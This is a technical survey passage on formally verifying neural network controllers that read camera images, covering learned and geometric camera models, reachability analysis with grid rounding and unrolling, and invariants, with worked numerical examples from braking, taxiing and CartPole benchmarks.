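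Sun and colleagues prove that the pieces cover the whole floor and that the image formula is exact on each one. For a robot with linear dynamics and a ReLU controller, a solver can then check which pieces the robot can move between in one step. Working backwards from the obstacles gives a set of starting states from which the robot never collides. The fixed heading is a severe restriction because, when a car steers, a·e changes along with its position and the formula is no longer linear.

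Perspective causes a similar problem for cameras. An ideal pinhole camera places a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at image position fX/Z, where f is the focal length, and no ReLU network can compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), together with ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, rather than by its position and pitch. This moves the division into the equations of motion, so the camera model only has to fill in the pixels between the two ends.

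A pixel should be on if the runway edge crosses one of its four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The sign of an expression linear in ζ₁ to ζ₅ shows which side an end lies on. ReLUs can compare these signs because a and b have the same sign when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The construction uses 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, which makes 34,816 neurons for both edges in a 16 by 16 image, compared with 256 in the controller.

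This network cannot exactly reproduce the pinhole camera's images, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. The camera's pixels are either 0 or 1, but the output of a ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1 as the aircraft moves. At best, it passes through grey values over a narrow band of positions, and a rigorous proof would have to allow for them.

The scene is also simple, with only two straight lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and no other markings, no weather and no noise. The aircraft flies towards the runway at a constant 25 metres per second and controls only its pitch. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give formulas for a complete landing, but their experiment checked only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe combination of position, altitude and pitch. They found the controller safe over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or two seconds of flight.

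Habeeb and colleagues model three-dimensional scenes with interval images, which give each pixel a lowest and a highest value. The interval image for a region of space encloses every picture the camera could render from that region. The pixel intervals are therefore derived from the scene instead of chosen by hand, but they still lose the links between pixels. Suppose a bright stripe moves from the left pixel to the right one as the car drifts, so that left = 1 − p and right = p for p between 0 and 1. The interval image lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1 independently, so it includes one picture with two stripes and another with none. Smaller regions reduce this error, but the verifier then has more of them to check.

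Estornell and colleagues keep more of these links by bounding each pixel's value between two linear functions of the scene's geometry. In the stripe example, such bounds would preserve the fact that the two pixels always add to 1. Their method first separates the scene into objects and gives each one a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. It then specifies how each object moves with the state. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, the upper arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The lower arm rotates by θ₂ and then shifts to the end of the upper arm, at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the upper arm's length in pixels.

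To find a pixel's value after a movement, the method traces the pixel back to its place in the original picture and interpolates between the neighbouring values there. It then layers the objects:

pixel = α · object + (1 − α) · background.

If a black arm (0) covers between 30% and 50% of a pixel on a white background (1), the pixel's value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Bound propagation carries these bounds through the controller and the dynamics, and the result is guaranteed to contain every state that the modelled system can reach. Estornell and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which all consist of flat drawn shapes. A road scene would be much harder, because more of a parked car's side comes into view as the camera passes, and moving a flat cut-out of the rear view cannot produce those pixels.

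These methods need someone to describe the scene first. Geng and colleagues consider geometric bounds effective for structured settings such as runways and lane markings, but poorly suited to less orderly ones. Image generators instead learn the scene from examples, but Estornell and colleagues object that a bound over generated images may miss images the real camera records.

### Cameras learned from images

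*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the taxiing study by Katz, Corso and colleagues, used a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image from a state and some random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. The training set contained 10,000 flight simulator images taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway. Each showed the view from a camera on the aircraft's wing, reduced to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels.

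The generator had two latent inputs, each between −1 and 1, meant to represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is visible. After training, Katz and colleagues replaced the convolutional generator with a simpler network of four layers, each with 256 ReLUs, because most verifiers could not handle the original. When they trained this smaller network directly against the discriminator, it produced only views from between the dashes. Training it to copy the larger generator's output worked much better.

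The generator drew distorted images when its two latent inputs were near the ends of their range, so Katz and colleagues limited both to ±0.8 for the proof, which removed 36% of the latent square. To check what the generator could still draw, they used a verifier to search for the generated image closest to each training image. The smaller range made little difference to these distances, where a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. This check can reveal real images that the generator misses, but it does not count implausible images that it adds, and it used the training images instead of new ones.

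They proved that, for every image the restricted generator can produce, an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

An image generator can take a learned code as input instead of the vehicle's state. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each 5,120-pixel image into a code of eight numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. They grouped the codes by steering command, took the region spanned by each group, and connected the decoder's output to the controller's input. One requirement was that every code in the region for moderate right turns, with commands from 0.1 to 0.4, produce a command in that range.

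Two controllers met all five requirements on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. When the training images varied in brightness by up to 20% either way, one controller failed the requirement for moderate right turns and the other still passed. But by the formal definition, each group consists of images for which the controller already gives a command in the required range, so the proof mainly shows that mixtures of their codes do not produce a very different command. The result is also open-loop, because nothing connects a code to the car's position. For example, the fact that the car is 0.3 metres off centre does not determine which codes to check. Parameshwaran and Wang leave closed-loop analysis to future work.

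Geng and colleagues returned to generating images from the state but removed the latent inputs, so their model draws exactly one image for each state. It takes the two state variables that affect the picture and returns a 96 by 96 grey image. Most of this image is background that the controller ignores. To find the pixels that matter, they blank out one small patch of a training image at a time and measure how much the command changes. Errors in influential pixels then count for more in training, and a second term compares the commands directly:

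loss = weighted pixel error + λ (C(generated image) − C(real image))².

The second term greatly reduced the error in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Without it, the average error in the command, which ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.248, even though the pixel error was small. With λ = 0.1, the command error fell to 0.018. The average gap between the car's path with generated images and its path with real ones fell from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%.

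Raising λ much further made the images less accurate without improving the commands. At λ = 100, the pixel error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as at λ = 0, yet the paths still matched well. Geng and colleagues conclude that such a model fits the controller instead of the camera. Even at λ = 0.1, the controller affects which pixels the model gets right, so an engineer who changes the controller should retrain the camera model and check it again.

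Akinwande and colleagues, by contrast, trained their model on images alone, without the controller's responses. They also gave a latent input a physical meaning, which in their colour model for emergency braking is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 240 simulated drives in CARLA, each with a fixed sun height, and used 150 of them for training.

The state passes through the main network, which determines where things appear in the image. The sun's height enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each layer of the picture:

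new layer = (1 + γ(z)) · layer + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The verifier has to bound a product of two varying quantities here, and it uses flat surfaces above and below the curved one. Suppose a brightness factor x lies in [0.8, 1.2] and a pixel value y in [0.4, 0.6]. Since (1.2 − x)(y − 0.4) cannot be negative,

xy ≤ 1.2y + 0.4x − 0.48.

In the middle of both ranges this gives 0.52, and the true product is 0.5, so little accuracy is lost. The design can brighten, darken or fade the features in a picture, but it probably represents moving shadows poorly, because the layers that set each feature's position do not depend on the sun.

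### How closely the generated images match

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with earlier GANs on images they had kept out of their own training data. Pixel error in the table is the root mean square difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Task and camera model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
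|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, small GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Grey braking, GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grey braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour braking, GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

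The colour braking model has the largest lead in pixel error, but that comparison favours it. Akinwande and colleagues gave it the true height of the sun for each test image but set the GAN's latent inputs to the middle of their range. A fairer test would search for the best latent values for each image, as Katz and colleagues did. The training loss also rewarded structural similarity directly, which partly explains a high score on that measure. The test drives came from the same batch of simulations as the model's training drives, whereas the braking GANs came from Cai and colleagues, who did not publish their training data.

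The other rows suggest that the improvement is real. The grey model still scored 0.713 against 0.449 without receiving the sun's height. On the taxiing images, the new models beat the small GAN by much less, but the small GAN had been trained on the test images.

Even the best braking model has a pixel error of 0.118, which is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, and its images have only 32 by 32 pixels. The effect of such an error depends on the controller. A large error in the sky might not change the controller's command, while a small one on the car ahead might change it a lot. Comparing commands directly, as Geng and colleagues did, is therefore more informative for a safety proof than a similarity score.

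### The dispute over latent inputs

Geng and colleagues argue that latent inputs harm verification. A GAN's latent inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to real conditions. The verifier has to cover a wide range of latent values to be safe, and the resulting set contains many images that the camera would never record. To test this, they compared their model with a GAN that had two latent inputs. The table gives the average error in the command on test images and the average width of the interval that a verifier computed for the robustness of a temporal property over 20 steps.

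| Task | Command error, GAN | Command error, no latent inputs | Interval width, GAN | Interval width, no latent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

Removing the latent inputs made the bounds tighter on every task, and about 69 times tighter on CartPole. The new training loss contributed little, since the CartPole interval was already down to 0.015 without the loss term that compares commands.

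CartPole is a poor test of whether latent inputs are useful, because the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the whole picture. The latent inputs have nothing left to represent, so any variation they add is an error. The experiment shows that unnecessary latent inputs are harmful, but not how to handle a road where the view from the same position can be quite different at noon and at dusk.

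Akinwande and colleagues argue that a model without latent inputs is easier to verify because it has no variation to cover. If it produces one image for each distance to the car ahead, a proof covers at most one kind of lighting. If it was trained on images from many kinds of lighting, it produces a blend that may not match any real condition. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not handle large changes in lighting or cluttered backgrounds well.

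The earlier drift example, in which fog added a constant error to the steering, shows both risks. Let the error now depend on the lighting z, with p(t) again the car's offset from the lane centre:

u(t) = 0.1z − 0.1p(t).

In steady light the car settles at p = z. Suppose that z lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the actual road and that the lane allows 0.668 metres of drift. A car that starts at the centre then drifts at most 0.5 metres.

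A camera model with the correct range for z gives the correct bound of 0.5 metres, and the proof succeeds. If the latent inputs have no clear meaning and their range happens to correspond to z between −1 and 1, the bound is 1 metre and the proof fails, although the car is safe. A model without latent inputs, trained on average lighting, has z = 0 and predicts that the car stays in the centre. The proof with this model succeeds, but it would also succeed on a road where z reached 1 and the car left its lane.

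The false reassurance is dangerous, whereas the false alarm wastes effort, so latent inputs are worth the extra work wherever conditions vary. Their ranges should correspond to something an engineer can measure. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the GAN for grey braking images has four latent inputs, each between −0.01 and 0.01. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the proof covers dusk, rain or neither. A range of sun heights is much clearer, but it leaves out rain, fog, road surfaces and other makes of car, each of which would need its own latent input and training images.

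### Weather that stays the same and weather that flickers

A camera model with latent inputs also needs a rule for how those inputs change over time. During training, Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun's height fixed within each drive. Their proofs let it change freely at every step, so they cover a steady sun but also impossible sequences. The real sun moves by at most 0.05 degrees during one of their 11.9-second braking runs, but the proofs allow it to jump between the horizon and the top of the sky with every image, 20 times a second.

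For some single-frame controllers, the impossible sequences cost nothing. In the lighting example, the offset follows p(t+1) = 0.9p(t) + 0.1z(t). A constant z of 0.5 takes the car towards 0.5 metres, and no flickering sequence can take it further. But suppose the controller overcorrects and steers back by 1.9p instead of 0.1p. Then

p(t+1) = −0.9p(t) + 0.1z(t),

and the car swings from one side of the centre to the other. In steady light, a car that starts at the centre never goes more than 0.05 metres from it. If z alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, each change adds to the swing, and the car approaches 0.5 metres. A proof that lets the lighting change freely would therefore have to allow ten times the offset that steady lighting can cause.

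One way to model steady conditions is to treat z as part of the state, with the rule z(t+1) = z(t). The verifier then divides the range of z into slices and analyses a whole drive for each slice. The analysis still allows the lighting to flicker within a slice, but much less. With ten slices, the bound for the overcorrecting controller falls from 0.5 to about 0.074 metres, and the analysis takes ten times as much computation. Dividing the range would be useless if z could change freely, because the verifier would have to consider every sequence of slices, and ten slices over the 238 steps of a braking run would give 10^238 sequences.

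The assumption of steady conditions is sometimes wrong. A proof for constant lighting does not cover the sudden change when a car enters a tunnel, and sensor noise varies from frame to frame. For the taxiing aircraft, the latent inputs represent the visible part of a centreline dash, which changes in a regular pattern as the aircraft rolls forward, so neither constant nor independent values describe it. Adding the aircraft's position along the runway to the state would describe the pattern exactly, but the verifier would then have to divide three state variables instead of two.

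The choice matters more for a controller that reads several frames. To build its window, the camera model draws one image for each of the last k states. Suppose a two-frame controller mistakes changes in brightness for sideways motion, so that

p(t+1) = 0.9p(t) + 0.3(z(t) − z(t−1)),

with z again between −0.5 and 0.5. In steady light the last term is zero, and a car that starts at the centre stays there. If the lighting can change freely, the largest possible offset is 0.3 metres, which happens when the lighting stays at its lowest value and then jumps to its highest.

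A verifier that bounds each window separately gets a far worse answer, because it treats the brightness difference as a free number between −1 and 1 at every step. This allows the lighting to rise by the full amount repeatedly without ever falling, so the computed offset grows towards 3 metres. To avoid this, the verifier has to use the same image and the same z(t) in both windows that contain frame t.

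## Tracking all possible states over many control steps

With a camera model in place, a verifier can compute where a vehicle might be after a given number of control steps. The standard method, forward reachability, starts from a small box of vehicle states and repeats four operations:

1. Bound the images that the camera model can produce from any state in the box.
2. Bound the commands that the controller can give for any of those images.
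3. Apply the vehicle dynamics to all the states and commands, which gives a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Enclose that set in a new box and start again.

The verifier usually does the first two in one calculation, because the camera model and the controller form a single network.

The emergency braking benchmark of Cai and colleagues provides an example. The state is the distance d to a stopped vehicle, in metres, and the car's speed v, in metres per second. The controller gives a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times a second. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the dynamics are

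d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.05 v(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u(t)).

Suppose the box covers distances from 30 to 30.6 and speeds from 10.2 to 10.5, and the verifier proves that u lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The car then decelerates at 4.69 to 5.23 m/s², and the next box covers distances from 29.475 to 30.09 and speeds from 9.94 to 10.27. If every speed in the box reaches zero before any distance does, every run from the starting box stops in time.

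The new box is slightly larger than the old one in both directions. Some of the growth reflects states the car can reach, but the rest comes from combinations that cannot occur, such as the fastest car always braking the least. Over hundreds of steps, this extra growth can make the box too large for the proof to succeed.

### How the errors build up

The problem already appears in a system with one number:

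x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 x(t).

Each step halves x, so a starting range of [−1, 1] shrinks to about [−0.001, 0.001] after ten steps. If the verifier treats x(t) and 0.5x(t) as unrelated, it subtracts a value in [−0.5, 0.5] from one in [−1, 1] and gets a range of [−1.5, 1.5]. Each step multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the computed range is about [−57.7, 57.7], which is 59,049 times too wide. In a car, 0.5x(t) corresponds to the steering correction. A verifier that bounds the steering first and then adds it to the position ignores the fact that a car on the right steers left.

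Dividing the range into cells prevents this explosion. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* analyses each cell of a grid separately and rounds the result outwards to whole cells after each step. With ten cells of width 0.2, the outermost cell [0.8, 1] leads to [0.8 − 0.5, 1 − 0.4] = [0.3, 0.6]. The range is therefore [−0.6, 0.6] after one step and [−0.4, 0.4] after two. It then stops shrinking, because the cell [0.2, 0.4] leads to [0, 0.3], which the method rounds outwards to [0, 0.4].

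Cai and colleagues call the precision lost within a step "one-step error". It comes mainly from ignoring the link between state and command. Multi-step error comes from rounding the set of possible states outwards to whole cells between steps.

### Joining the dynamics and the steps together

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by making the vehicle dynamics part of the network, which they call composition. The verifier then bounds the next state directly instead of bounding the command first. In the one-number example, it would treat x − 0.5x as 0.5x, and the grid method would settle at [−0.2, 0.2] instead of [−0.4, 0.4].

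The braking car's dynamics are linear, so they can form an extra layer. This approach failed for the taxiing aircraft, whose turning rate depends on the tangent of the steering angle. The verifier's first rough range for the angle was so wide that the tangent had no finite bound. Cai and colleagues instead computed exact star sets for the network and approximated the dynamics with a linear formula around each set, adding a margin for the error. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) handles nonlinear dynamics for controllers that read the state directly. It places linear upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear function, so that bound propagation can pass through the function as it would through any other layer. Branch and bound can then split either a neuron or a state variable at any step of the run.

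To reduce multi-step error, Cai and colleagues unroll several control steps into one larger network and round to cells only at the end. They also check the steps in between, because they could otherwise miss a collision that happens before the last step.

Both remedies helped with the taxiing aircraft, whose grid has 16,384 cells. From one starting cell, the original method found 55 cells that the aircraft could be in after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and composition with two-step unrolling reduced it to 25. From a wide range of starting positions, the aircraft eventually settles in a region near the centre of the runway. This region has 661 cells under the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with both composition and unrolling.

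All three methods could prove that the aircraft settles, so the extra accuracy did not change that result. But when Cai and colleagues made the cells twice as wide in both directions, only two-step unrolling could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. On the original grid, two-step unrolling took 3,955 hours of total computing time, compared with 51 hours for composition alone.

### Why faster control is harder to verify

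The braking benchmark divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe using composition without unrolling, even for an almost stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle.

Rounding explains this result. A car in the slowest cells moves at most 0.015 metres in one step of 0.05 seconds. The computed set then slightly overlaps the next cell, so the method adds the whole cell. The computed set can therefore advance 0.6 metres in every step, which is equivalent to 12 m/s. The car also never stops in the analysis, because one step of braking at less than 6 m/s² removes less than 0.3 m/s, and the method rounds the speed range back up to the full cell. After about 100 steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

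More time between roundings gives the car a chance to leave its cell. An engineer can increase this time by unrolling more steps or running the controller less often. The table lists Cai and colleagues' results, ordered by time between roundings.

| Time between roundings | Control frequency | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
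| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

The number of cells proved safe depends almost entirely on the time between roundings rather than on the control frequency itself. Slower control is slightly more dangerous, with simulations finding collisions from 3,463 cells at 20 Hz, 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. But with three steps unrolled, the number of unresolved cells fell from 3,868 at 20 Hz to 740 at 10 Hz and 348 at 5 Hz. An engineer who chose the frequency with the largest verified region would therefore choose 5 Hz, the least safe of the three.

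*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, a study from Stony Brook University, found the same pattern for the taxiing aircraft. The group could verify 90% of cells at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz.

The group then analysed a controller that updates its command continuously. Around each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula for the command plus a margin of error. This turns the closed loop into a differential equation, which a standard reachability tool can track through a whole time step before any rounding. The formula must be valid everywhere the aircraft might go during that step, so they guessed a region from simulations and enlarged it until the computed path stayed inside. The verified share was 84%.

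This figure depends on margins that the group mostly could not prove. They used two verifiers to check that the network's output always stays within the margin, and for about 80% of cells both were inconclusive. In a few of the remaining cells, the output was about 5% outside the margin. Widening the margins by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, which is encouraging, but most of the margins remain unproven. The continuous model also omits the delay between frames, which every real camera has.

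### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this shows in general which states are safe, while forward reachability suits questions about one particular set of starting states.

Cai and colleagues used a backward search to get the braking results in the table. They first computed which cells each cell can lead to, then reversed these links. Starting from the collision cells, the algorithm marks every cell that can lead to a marked cell and stops when it finds no more. The unmarked cells are safe. The reversed links still contain all the rounding errors from the forward calculations.

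Akinwande and colleagues follow each box forward without rounding it to grid cells. Their procedure tries cheap methods first:

1. Simulate 5,000 random runs from the cell. One confirmed collision falsifies the cell.
2. Compute bounds step by step until every speed in the box is zero.
3. Adjust the slopes of the linear envelopes, and split the cell into smaller boxes, usually up to 36 and at most 144.
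4. Unroll several steps and bound them together.
5. Carry the forward bounds to an intermediate step, then show by working backwards that no state there can still lead to a collision.

A simple version of the last step needs no images. Suppose the forward analysis shows that the car is at least 12 metres away and moving at no more than 7 m/s. The modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s² even without braking, so it stops within 9.9 metres whatever the controller does. The verifier can end the proof there instead of following the car until it stops.

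With the image generator that Cai and colleagues had used for grey images, the procedure resolved all 10,000 cells at 20 Hz, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. Step-by-step bounds verified 2,208 cells, adjustment and splitting 551, unrolling 3, and backward analysis 3,774. The full run took 1,043 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, about 1,030 of them on cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved.

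Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why unrolling settled so few cells. One possible reason is that unrolling helped Cai and colleagues mainly by reducing the number of roundings, whereas the new procedure does no rounding.

Under the model's constants, a car with speed v stops within about v²/5.06 + 0.025v metres without braking, so about 3,775 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes. Another 3,300 or so cells contain a starting point from which even full braking comes too late. The images the controller receives can therefore affect the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells.

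Nearly all the falsified cells are ones that no controller could make safe. The number of cells that are safe without braking is almost the same as the 3,774 that backward analysis settled, so the two sets probably mostly overlap. If so, most of the 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues verified at 20 Hz are also safe without braking, since all of them are among the 3,774. Their 10 Hz result must include nearly 2,000 cells where braking is needed, and the result of Akinwande and colleagues includes about 2,760. Verifying those cells is the main achievement, because the proof depends on how the network responds to images.

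### Colour images and attention layers

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own camera model, which takes the height of the sun as an input. They verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. Another 1,825 cells were unresolved, 1,822 of them because they had not yet been analysed. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. On grey images, the first 80% of cells took 160 hours and the last 20% took 880.

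For the colour result, they also replaced the original controller's distance-estimation network, which contains an attention layer, with a convolutional network. An attention layer compares features from different parts of the image and combines them according to how well they match. A verifier then has to bound products of quantities that all vary with the image, which is hard to do tightly. The table shows how many cells the procedure verified with each kind of distance network in about 10 GPU-hours.

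| Distance network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original attention network | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

At similar size and accuracy, attention halved the number of verified cells. The original network was more than twice as accurate as the others but twelve times slower to verify than the convolutional one. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate controller and one that is practical to verify.

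Cai and colleagues had verified 5,707 cells for the original attention-based controller with a different image generator, but only at 10 Hz. Their three-step analysis took 3,609 hours, compared with 374 hours for the grey convolutional version at the same frequency. When Akinwande and colleagues tried that generator, the problem did not fit in an H100's memory.

### Choosing a bounding tool and a place to split

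A verifier with limited time can compute tight bounds for a few large boxes or loose bounds for many small ones. Geng and colleagues compared four ways of bounding the camera model and controller over 20 steps, handling the dynamics the same way each time. They ran LiRPA, a software library for linear envelopes, in a mode that avoids a separate backward calculation for each neuron. The table gives the average width of the interval for the temporal formula's robustness, followed by the time per box.

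| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.695, 0.07 s | 0.315, 0.08 s | 1.533, 0.10 s | 1.960, 0.13 s |
| LiRPA | 0.013, 0.81 s | 0.171, 1.11 s | 0.847, 1.07 s | 0.624, 1.85 s |
| CROWN | 0.010, 53 s | 0.143, 71 s | 0.545, 74 s | 0.231, 98 s |
| Star sets | 0.010, 894 s | 0.161, 767 s | 0.571, 373 s | 0.205, 149 s |

Geng and colleagues chose LiRPA because CROWN took more than 50 times as long. CROWN's intervals were only slightly narrower on CartPole and MountainCar. They were much narrower on braking, so a slower method with fewer boxes might be worth testing there. Interval arithmetic was fast but too loose to be useful. On a version of CartPole where all four state variables vary, it analysed 132,689 boxes in 800 seconds and did not settle any part of the starting set.

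On average, the camera model and controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, and the dynamics caused the rest. For the largest boxes, the camera model and controller caused 83% to 96%. Splitting a box therefore helps mainly by narrowing the range of images.

Choosing which variable to split is difficult because some variables don't appear in the current image. For CartPole, the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The cart's speed barely affects whether this holds, and a single image doesn't show the speed. But the speed changes where the cart appears in later images, which widens the range of later commands.

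Geng and colleagues therefore test each variable by simulation. They cut the box in half along that variable, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the two runs' commands:

score = |u₁(0) − u₂(0)| + |u₁(1) − u₂(1)| + … + |u₁(T−1) − u₂(T−1)|.

The verifier normally splits the variable with the highest score. If the box seems to contain both safe and unsafe starting states, it instead cuts across the predicted boundary between them, because no bound could prove a mixed box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The verifier uses a statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulated runs to predict the boundary and to choose which boxes to analyse first. The predictions cannot make a proof unsound, since every verdict still comes from the verifier.

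The table shows how much of the starting set stayed unresolved after 800 seconds. The braking task here has four variables too, because the brake's strength and the car's deceleration without braking are uncertain.

| Variable to split | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| All four at once | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| The one that most changes the robustness | 63.36% | 60.96% |
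| The one that most changes the current command | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| The one that most changes commands over the whole run | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The rule based on the current command never split the cart's speed, while the new rule did so in 34% of its splits. On MountainCar and Pendulum, which have two variables each, the new rule was no better than the best simple rule. More than half of the braking set remained unresolved, even though the car always started 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 m/s and the proof covered only two seconds.

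### What a window of frames adds

All of these proofs concern controllers that read one frame at a time. For a window of k frames, the verifier has to track the last k vehicle states together:

S(t) = ( s(t−k+1), …, s(t) ).

At each step, the oldest state drops out and the new one enters. If the vehicle has n state variables and the window has k frames, S has k times n variables. For a five-frame window, the braking car would need 10 numbers instead of 2, and the verifier would need five copies of the camera model to generate the frames.

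If the lighting can change between frames, the verifier also has to track the latent inputs of the four earlier frames, because the next window reuses their images. The grey image generator has four latent inputs, so this adds 16 numbers. If the lighting is constant during a run, one set of four is enough.

A box around S loses the links between successive states. Suppose a car's sideways position follows

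p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.5 (p(t) − p(t−1)),

so that it moves half as far in each step as in the step before. Let both starting positions lie in [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. The later movements are then at most 0.05, 0.025 and so on, and the car never gets further than 1.1 from the centre.

A box that only records the range of each position allows p(t) = 1 and p(t−1) = −1 together. The computed limit on the next position is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and it rises to 3.5 in the following step and to about 355 after ten steps. Tracking the position and the latest movement, e(t) = p(t) − p(t−1), instead of two positions fixes the problem in this example. The equations become p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.5e(t) and e(t+1) = 0.5e(t), and ordinary intervals give the correct limit of 1.1. Linear envelopes and star sets can get the same result without a change of variables if they express both positions in terms of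 the starting state.

The dynamics also reduce the number of free quantities. If the vehicle model has no random disturbances, the oldest state in the window and the k − 1 commands since then determine the other states. For the braking car with five frames, this means 2 + 4 = 6 numbers instead of 10. Cutting each of them in half gives 64 smaller boxes instead of 1,024. That is still far more than the 4 for a single-frame controller, so a good rule for choosing which variable to split would matter even more.

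### What a hidden state adds

For a recurrent controller, the verifier tracks the vehicle state together with the hidden state. This avoids storing old frames, but a hidden state often has dozens of numbers. Splitting the range of each of 32 hidden numbers into just two intervals would produce a grid of more than four billion cells.

The links between position and memory matter too. If the controller's memory stores the car's previous position, the equations are the same as in the two-position example, and a box around position and memory again grows to 355. Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing the exact share of a controller's possible hidden states that lead to a violation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean satisfiability problem.

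Zhang and Xu keep the links exactly by computing pairs of starting and current states. For each pair, the hidden state and the vehicle state come from the same starting state. Restricting the starting states in these pairs to the permitted ones gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the current states to a collision region gives all the starting states that lead there. They recommend the forward method for proving safety because the set of permitted starting states is usually much smaller than the full range of states.

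The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with 8 memory units controls the carts, and another with 4 units approximates their physics, so the computed sets of states are exact for the two networks but not for the carts. The analysis covers five steps of 0.1 seconds. By the fifth step, nine ReLUs could each be active or inactive, which allows up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The grey convolutional controller in the braking benchmark has more than 8,000 ReLUs, so a recurrent camera controller of similar size would almost certainly need approximate sets.

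## Proving safety without a time limit

Braking ends when the car stops, so a verifier can follow it to the end. Lane keeping can go on for hours, and a step-by-step analysis would never finish. To prove that a car stays in its lane for unlimited time, a verifier can use an inductive invariant, here a set I of vehicle states that meets three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state lies in I.
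2. From any state in I, every possible next state also lies in I.
3. No unsafe state lies in I.

As with the invariants for hidden states, the car can never leave I, so by condition 3 it is never unsafe. Only condition 2 involves the network. To check it, the verifier has to bound the commands for every image the camera could record from states in I, but only for a single step, so errors no longer build up over hundreds of steps.

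The difficulty is finding a suitable set. The lane itself rarely works, because a car at its edge that is pointing outwards may be unable to stay inside.

The grid methods already produce such sets. For the taxiing aircraft, the set consists of the cells near the centreline where the aircraft settles. For the braking car, it consists of the cells that the backward search leaves unmarked. Both results hold without a time limit for controllers that read images, but they depend on an image generator.

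### How much perception error an invariant can absorb

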